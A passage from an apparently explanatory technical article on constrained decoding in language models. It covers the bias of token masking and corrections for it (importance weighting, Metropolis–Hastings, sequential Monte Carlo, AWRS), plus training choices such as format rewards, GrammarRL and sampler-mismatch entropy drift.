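Masking also produces what the program needs to correct its own bias. The *importance weight* of a masked text is its probability under the free model divided by its probability under the mask. This equals the product of the feasible masses at each step, Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T. In the example, the mask leaves the first token alone and then keeps 0.01 of the probability after A or 0.9 after B. For 1,000 masked texts, the weights work out like this:

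| First token | Masked texts | Weight of each | Total weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.01 | 9 | 9% |
| B | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 91% |

If the program now picks one of the 1,000 texts with probability proportional to its weight, the chosen text starts with A about 9% of the time, as it should.

This too is exact only as the number of sampled texts approaches infinity, and small samples leave much of the bias in place. With ten masked texts, there is a 35% chance that all of them start with A, and then no weighting can produce a text that starts with B. The final text starts with A 61% of the time if the program chooses among five texts, 39% with ten and 11% with 50.

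### Editing a valid text

Instead of weighting a batch, the program can repeatedly revise one text. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard form of Markov chain sampling:

1. Generate a masked text y.
2. Cut y at a random position and let the model write a new ending under the mask, which gives a candidate y′.
3. Replace y with y′ with probability

   min(1, [P(y′) · q(y | y′)] / [P(y) · q(y′ | y)])

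   where q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then return the current text.

The formula uses only the ratio of the two texts' probabilities, so the program doesn't have to compute the overall probability of a valid text. If the cut is always at the start, the formula reduces to the ratio of the importance weights. A move from an A text to a B text has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, so the program always accepts it, and it accepts the reverse move with probability 1/90.

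The chain's distribution converges to the correct one, and no step moves it further away. In the A/B example, the share of A falls from 90% to 34% after ten steps and to 9.3% after 50. The convergence proof requires only that the program sometimes cut at the very start, because otherwise the first token could never change.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the cut, using Llama 3.1 8B and ten steps. Relative to masking, a uniformly random cut reduced the KL divergence by a factor of 2.1, cutting more often where the model was uncertain reduced it by a factor of 2.4, and starting over each time reduced it by a factor of 5.1. Much of the distortion can arise at the beginning of the text, and a cut near the end leaves a bad beginning in place, whereas starting over replaces it.

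In the fuzzing tests, cutting the text where the model was uncertain produced the best seeds, which covered 33.7% of SQLite's code branches, compared with 28.3% for masked seeds and 29.9% for ASAp's. Starting over gave a distribution closer to the correct one but slightly less coverage, perhaps because small variations on a script are useful for testing. However, a ten-step chain needs about ten generations per text, and the method gives no way to tell how many steps are enough.

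### Sequential Monte Carlo

If the program computes importance weights only for finished texts, most of the model's computation goes to texts with tiny weights. *Sequential Monte Carlo* uses the weights during generation. The program writes several texts, called *particles*, in parallel. After each token, it multiplies each particle's weight by the feasible mass of that step. When the weights become uneven, it resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones, and then makes the weights equal again.

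Suppose nine of ten particles start with A and one with B. After the second token, the B particle holds 91% of the total weight, so resampling produces about nine copies of it. The copies continue separately but share the same beginning, and resampling can't recover a beginning that no particle had. Adding particles gives more variety and makes the method exact in the limit, but each one requires another forward pass through the model per token.

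Sampling more faithfully from the model's distribution doesn't guarantee a better single answer. *GrammarRL* (2026) tested sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles and added checks of the output against its source. This method scored 0.236 on a task called Gloss, while greedy masked decoding scored 0.339. The added checks may have hurt the score, but faithful sampling also returns some of the model's less likely answers, which greedy decoding mostly avoids.

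### Checking fewer tokens with AWRS

Computing either the mask or the feasible mass requires knowing which tokens are permitted. A grammar engine can find them quickly, but some constraints are arbitrary programs, such as a simulator that tests a plan, and running one on more than 100,000 candidate tokens at every step takes far too long. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that draws a token from the model and checks only that one. If the token fails, the method removes it from the candidates and draws again. The first token that passes has exactly the same distribution as one sampled under a full mask.

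Plain token-by-token resampling takes 1/Z checks on average, where Z is the total probability the model gives to valid tokens. The KL divergence between the masked distribution and the model's own is −log Z, so the number of checks grows exponentially with the divergence. Removing tokens that fail usually makes this growth much slower. An invalid token with probability p is then checked only if the program draws it before any valid token, which happens with probability p / (p + Z). The average number of failed checks is the sum of these probabilities over all invalid tokens.

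Suppose Z is 0.01. If a single invalid token holds the other 0.99, the program makes about one failed check before it finds a valid token, compared with 99 under plain resampling. If 9,900 invalid tokens hold 0.0001 each, it makes about 98. A step needs many checks when Z is small and many invalid tokens share the rest of the probability. Lipkin and colleagues measured the number of checks on a task where the model had to write strings that match a pattern. Most steps had a small divergence and needed only two or three checks, while harder steps needed more, so a model that fits the constraint better also runs faster.

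This sampler alone still has the distortion of masking. To correct it, the program needs Z, which it can no longer add up. *Adaptive weighted rejection sampling* (AWRS) estimates it by drawing on until a second token passes:

estimate of Z = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

Here ψ is the total probability of the tokens that failed before the first success, and n is the number of failures before the second success. If the only invalid token has probability 0.99, the estimate is usually 0.01 / 2 = 0.005. In the 1% of cases where the first draw passes, it is 0.5 or, very rarely, 1. The average is exactly 0.01, the total probability of the valid tokens. Single estimates can be far off, but sequential Monte Carlo remains valid as long as they are correct on average.

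Lipkin and colleagues tested AWRS with versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs. The second-to-last column is for ten texts generated without constraints, with the invalid ones discarded, and the last column is for AWRS with five particles.

| Task | No constraint | Masked distribution | Ten free texts | AWRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0 | 56.9 | 60.0 | 60.8 |
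| JSON records | 68.3 | 78.1 | 84.5 | 90.3 |
| Planning goals | 3.2 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 52.8 |
| Pattern matching | 57.0 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 99.0 |

On a fifth task, designing drug-like molecules, AWRS and the masked distribution had the same quality score. AWRS took 2.6 to 5 times as long as drawing one text from the masked distribution. For database queries, the ten free texts did about as well as AWRS in half the time, which fits rejection's high success rate on that task.

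The large gain on planning goals probably comes from using several particles as well as from correcting the proportions. In planning, the check can accept a prefix that has no valid continuation, so a single masked text can end in failure. With several particles, others may survive. On pattern matching and molecules, where weighting brought no gain, the check accepts a prefix only if it has a valid ending.

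The number of checks matters most when each one is slow. Lipkin and colleagues could run a full mask only on pattern matching, where it took 6.9 seconds per text. Drawing and checking one token at a time took 0.13 seconds, with about the same accuracy. But particles add computing time, and Parys and colleagues could not finish a single text when they ran AWRS with ten particles on their fuzzing grammars.

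### Rare validity and late checks

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues required SQLite scripts to contain a specific line that sets a time limit, which the model almost never writes without being told. When Parys and colleagues tried the same rule, whole-output rejection produced no valid script in 2,000 attempts, and fewer than one in a thousand of CARS's attempts succeeded. CARS helps little here because each failure removes only a tiny share of the invalid texts. If a text must have a certain word in position 20, for example, the program detects the error only after 19 unconstrained tokens, and the next attempt will probably begin with a different sequence. Parys and colleagues recommend approximate methods for such rules, since a mask can force the required line into every text.

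If the program can check the constraint only at the end, a mask doesn't help, and particles, the Markov chain and CARS do little better than rejecting whole outputs. Suppose the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals 24. Almost any beginning can still lead to 24, so until the last few tokens the mask removes nothing and the particles' weights stay equal. If 1% of the model's expressions equal 24, ten particles have a 90% chance of containing no valid expression. The Markov chain needs a valid text to start from, and CARS rules out failed expressions one at a time.

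## Should a language model be trained with the constraint on?

Corrected samplers leave the model unchanged and require extra computation for every text. Training can instead change the model so that one masked pass gives a good answer. An engineer can train the model without the mask and apply it only at use, reward valid output during training, or have the model generate text under the mask during training too.

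Training without the constraint is the most flexible option, because the same model can serve a different schema for every request. But step-by-step masking distorts the output when the model chooses a beginning that looks promising but leaves only poor valid endings, and this training doesn't teach the model to avoid such beginnings.

### Format rewards and accepted samples

A *format reward* gives a text 1 if it is valid and 0 if not. This is equivalent to subtracting 1 for each invalid text, because the two rewards differ only by a constant, which the baseline removes. The model writes without a mask, so it has to learn the format.

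Many language models train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt. In the version that *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If one of 16 answers is valid, it gets an advantage of 0.94 and the others get −0.06 each. If none is valid, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

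If each answer has a 1% chance of being valid, a group of 16 has a 15% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁶) of containing at least one valid answer. That chance rises to 81% at a validity rate of 10% and falls to 1.6% at a rate of 0.1%. If an answer must also be correct to earn the reward, and a quarter of valid answers are, then 4% of groups provide a training signal at a 1% validity rate. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) filters out groups whose answers all receive the same reward before each update, which saves the compute of training on them, but the model must still generate them.

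Giving partial credit to invalid texts can help, because a group with no valid text can still produce an update if the reward scores some of its texts higher than others. *GrammarRL* cites an earlier method, Schema Reinforcement Learning, that uses a fine-grained JSON validator as its reward.

*Fine-tuning on accepted samples* is a form of resampling. The model writes freely, a program discards the texts that fail a check, and the model trains to imitate the rest. According to the survey *DeepSeek* (2025), the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 collected 600,000 reasoning examples by rejection sampling. If Z is the probability that a whole text is valid, the two methods are related by

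∇Z = Z · E[ ∇ log π(y) | y is valid ]

The left side is the expected gradient of the format reward, and the expectation on the right is the direction fine-tuning follows. Both methods therefore start in the same direction, but at Z = 0.01 the fine-tuning gradient is 100 times as large. However, fine-tuning first needs accepted texts, and collecting 1,000 of them would take about 100,000 attempts.

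A model that perfectly imitated its accepted texts would have the correct conditional distribution. In the earlier example, it would correctly start 9% of texts with A, and a mask would have nothing left to remove. If it were trained instead on texts generated with the mask, which is tempting when valid texts are rare, it would learn to start with A 90% of the time unless those texts were given importance weights.

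Repeating the procedure can be unstable. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle with rewards of 1 and 0, using a sampler whose weights differed slightly from the model's. With a fixed sampler, this amounts to fine-tuning on accepted samples, and training was stable. When they refreshed the sampler from the model after every step, rewards of 1 and 0 became the least stable of the three kinds of reward they tried. The model was learning to imitate a slightly inaccurate copy of itself, and each refresh carried the error into the next copy.

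### GrammarRL

*GrammarRL* avoids the wait for valid texts by applying the grammar whenever the model writes. Every candidate is valid, so a format reward would be the same for all of them, and the method needs some other measure of quality. It takes this measure from a frozen copy of the original model. One update works as follows:

1. The model writes three random candidates under the grammar. Beam search, which extends the three most probable partial texts in parallel, supplies a fourth.
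2. The frozen model computes a *direct reward*, the average log-probability of the candidate's tokens given the input.
3. The frozen model computes a *reverse reward*, the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the candidate. A candidate that leaves out information makes the input harder to reconstruct.
4. The program scales the two rewards to a similar spread and averages them. A candidate's advantage is its reward minus the average of the other three.
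5. The update raises or lowers the log-probability of the whole candidate according to its advantage.

All these log-probabilities come from the model without its mask. Suppose A and B can each be followed by only one valid token, which ends the text. Without the mask, the text that starts with A has a probability of 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.009, and the one that starts with B has a probability of 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09. Their direct rewards are −2.4 and −1.2, so B's is higher. With the mask, the probabilities would be 0.9 and 0.1, and A's reward would be higher.

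The advantage applies to every token of a candidate, including the first, so a bad ending lowers the probability of the beginning that led to it. Training can therefore offset the mask's failure to account for later tokens. But maximising the reward would make the model start with B nearly every time, when it should do so in 91% of texts. The method suits tasks that need one good answer rather than faithful samples.

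The loss also includes a term meant to keep the model close to the frozen one, equal to 0.02 times the difference between their log-probabilities for the candidate. As written, the term does little to keep them close, because the frozen model's log-probability has no gradient and the term only lowers every advantage by 0.02. The direct reward probably does more, because it favours texts to which the frozen model assigns high probability.

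The experiments used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks were translating English into glosses (written labels for signs), classifying scientific abstracts, and extracting names from sentences. Training used 2,000 to 4,000 inputs without answers, but each prompt included 1 to 20 solved examples. The table gives scores out of 100 on each task's measure, always with the mask on. The trained models used greedy decoding.

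| Task and model size | Frozen, greedy | Frozen, beam search | Direct reward only | Reverse reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses, 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 55.4 | 57.0 |
| Glosses, 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 64.8 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| Glosses, 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts, 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 28.8 | 30.9 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts, 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 43.7 | 52.6 | 49.2 |
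| Abstracts, 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 62.2 | 56.0 |
| Names, 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 54.8 | 57.8 |
| Names, 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 81.2 |
| Names, 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 86.1 | 59.7 | 78.7 |

Training with both rewards beat greedy decoding of the frozen model in all nine cases, by 9.8 points on average. It lost to beam search on names at every model size, by 7 points with the largest model. Each configuration had only one training run, so small gaps, such as the 1-point gap on abstracts, could be chance.

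Each reward alone encouraged a different shortcut. On names, direct-only training of the smallest model left 24% of the fields that needed a name empty, compared with 9% for the frozen model, because an empty field is always valid and easy to predict. Reverse-only training cut this to 2% but scored lower than direct-only training, presumably because the model filled fields with wrong names. On glosses, reverse-only training produced more traps. In one such trap, the frozen model began with "THE", and the grammar then forced it to write "THEREFORE-DESC", although the model gave the later tokens almost no probability. A similar trap, "THERE-DESC", rose from 33 to 140 occurrences per test set as the reverse reward's share increased from 0% to 100%.

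The number of random candidates mattered little, but widening the training beam from three to ten lowered the smallest model's gloss score from 57.0 to 47.0. The method beat importance sampling with ten masked texts on glosses and names but lost to it on abstracts, 40.0 to 44.2.

No experiment tested the model without the mask after training, or trained it without the mask on the same rewards. The results therefore show that the whole procedure helps, but not how much of the gain comes from training under the grammar. A new grammar also requires a new training run.

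### When the sampler and the update disagree

Naive masking samples under a mask but computes the score from the full distribution. The resulting error vanishes if the advantages average to zero at every step. In text they usually don't, because the baseline is an average over whole answers. As Marek and Ryabinin point out, the expected advantage is positive after a promising beginning and negative after a mistake. In *GrammarRL*, the update therefore tends to raise the total probability of permitted tokens after good beginnings and lower it after bad ones.

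The same mismatch arises without a grammar. Many systems sample with *top-p*, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, or with *top-k*, which keeps the k most probable. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. With p = 0.95, the sampler drops the third and draws the others with probabilities 0.63 and 0.37. If every draw has the same advantage c and the update uses the full probabilities, the three logits change on average in proportion to

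c · [0.03, 0.02, −0.05]

A positive c sharpens the distribution, and a negative c makes the rare token more likely, although the reward has expressed no preference.

Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) prove in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that, to first order, a positive shift in the advantages lowers the entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability) and a negative shift raises it. The law holds for every sampler that favours tokens that already have high probability under the model. It doesn't cover grammar masks, which can remove the most likely token. With a grammar mask, a positive shift still pulls the model towards the sampler, and the pull can be much stronger than with top-p, because a grammar may remove 99% of the probability while top-p removes at most 5%.

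A shift can arise even when a group's advantages sum to zero, because long answers contribute more tokens. If a correct answer of 100 tokens has advantage 0.5 and a wrong one of 300 tokens has −0.5, the average advantage per token is −0.25. Wrong answers tend to be longer, partly because many of them run into the length limit.

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on mathematics, using top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95 and counting cut-off answers as failures. Entropy exploded within about 17 steps, and accuracy on held-out problems fell from 46% to zero by step 50. Pushing the model away from the sampler increases the total probability of the tokens that truncation removes, which makes the next push stronger, whereas a pull towards the sampler weakens as the model approaches it. Choosing the baseline so that the average advantage per token was zero only delayed the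 explosion by 17 or 18 steps, because wrong answers also passed through less confident states, where truncation removes more probability.

### Replaying the mask in the update

The direct remedy is to use the masked score from the discrete case, so that the sampler and the update share one distribution. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls this "Keep Sampling Mask". The program saves the set of tokens that truncation kept at each step and applies the same mask to the current model when it computes the update. DeepSeek's developers still wanted truncation because it avoids sampling extremely unlikely tokens and then training on them. They report that top-p with the saved mask kept the model's language consistent, but they give no figures.

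Later systems adopted the idea, including NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.logits_sampling_utils*, which applies the same top-k and top-p filters when it computes log-probabilities for training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) gives the formula for replaying the mask but switches truncation off in its own experiments, which is simpler. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) notes that the top-p set can change abruptly with the parameters, so the formula gives the true gradient only between those changes. The proof for masked games excluded this case.

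Importance ratios can't correct the drift caused by truncation. For every kept token, the ratio of the full probability to the sampler's equals the total probability kept. If that total is 0.95, multiplying by it shrinks the drift by 5% but doesn't change its direction. Wang and colleagues measured the drift by comparing two ways of treating cut-off answers, which pushed entropy in opposite directions under truncation. Exact ratios left 98% of the difference, while replaying the mask removed nearly all of it.

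In another experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model was trained further from a checkpoint with 78.7% accuracy. After ten more steps with the mismatch, accuracy averaged 75.3%. With the mask in the update, it averaged 84.2%, about the same as without truncation. The checkpoint came from a run with the mismatch, so part of the gain may be recovery from earlier damage. Of 55 systems and recipes with a disclosed training sampler, seven still had an uncorrected mismatch.

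*Taming the Tail* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and trains a truncated policy. It drops tokens less than about two millionths as likely as the top one, because the generating and training software disagree most about rare tokens. Truncation changes the expected reward by at most the largest reward times the number of tokens times the greatest probability removed at any step. If it removes a millionth of the probability at each of 16,384 steps, the limit is 1.6% of the largest reward. The limit is too loose to be useful for a grammar that removes most of the probability.

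Programs can replay a grammar mask in the same way. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) restricts a model's choice of conversational strategy to a list of labels and computes the old and new probabilities over only the permitted labels. For the reply, which has no such constraint, it computes them over the whole vocabulary.

### What each option teaches the model

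The table assumes that 1% of the model's free texts are valid before training.

| Option | Learning signal | Texts the model tries | If the mask is missing later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train freely, mask at use | None about the format | Mostly invalid | Mostly invalid output |
| Format reward | None in 85% of groups of 16 | Mostly invalid | More valid output, if training succeeds |
| Fine-tune on accepted samples | One example per 100 texts | Mostly invalid, but trains only on valid ones | More valid output |
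| Mask in sampling and update | Whenever quality rewards differ | Only valid ones | Little reason to expect valid output |
| Mask in sampling only | The same, plus drift | Only valid ones | Depends on the drift |

Replaying the mask during training gives the cleanest gradient for the deployed process. But it gives the model little signal to learn the constraint itself, as with masked game agents and robots trained behind a safety filter. This does no harm if the grammar engine always runs.

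The mask could also provide a training signal about the format before the model writes a valid text without it. The engine lists the permitted tokens at every step, so the program can compute their total probability and add its negative logarithm to the loss. Lassoued and colleagues used a similar term for job scheduling. In text, though, this term could make the distortion permanent. After the model starts with A, the extra loss would raise the probability of the valid ending from 1% towards 100%, but it would not directly correct the first step, where the mask permits both tokens. The model would learn to write the valid ending without the mask but still start with A about 90% of the time.
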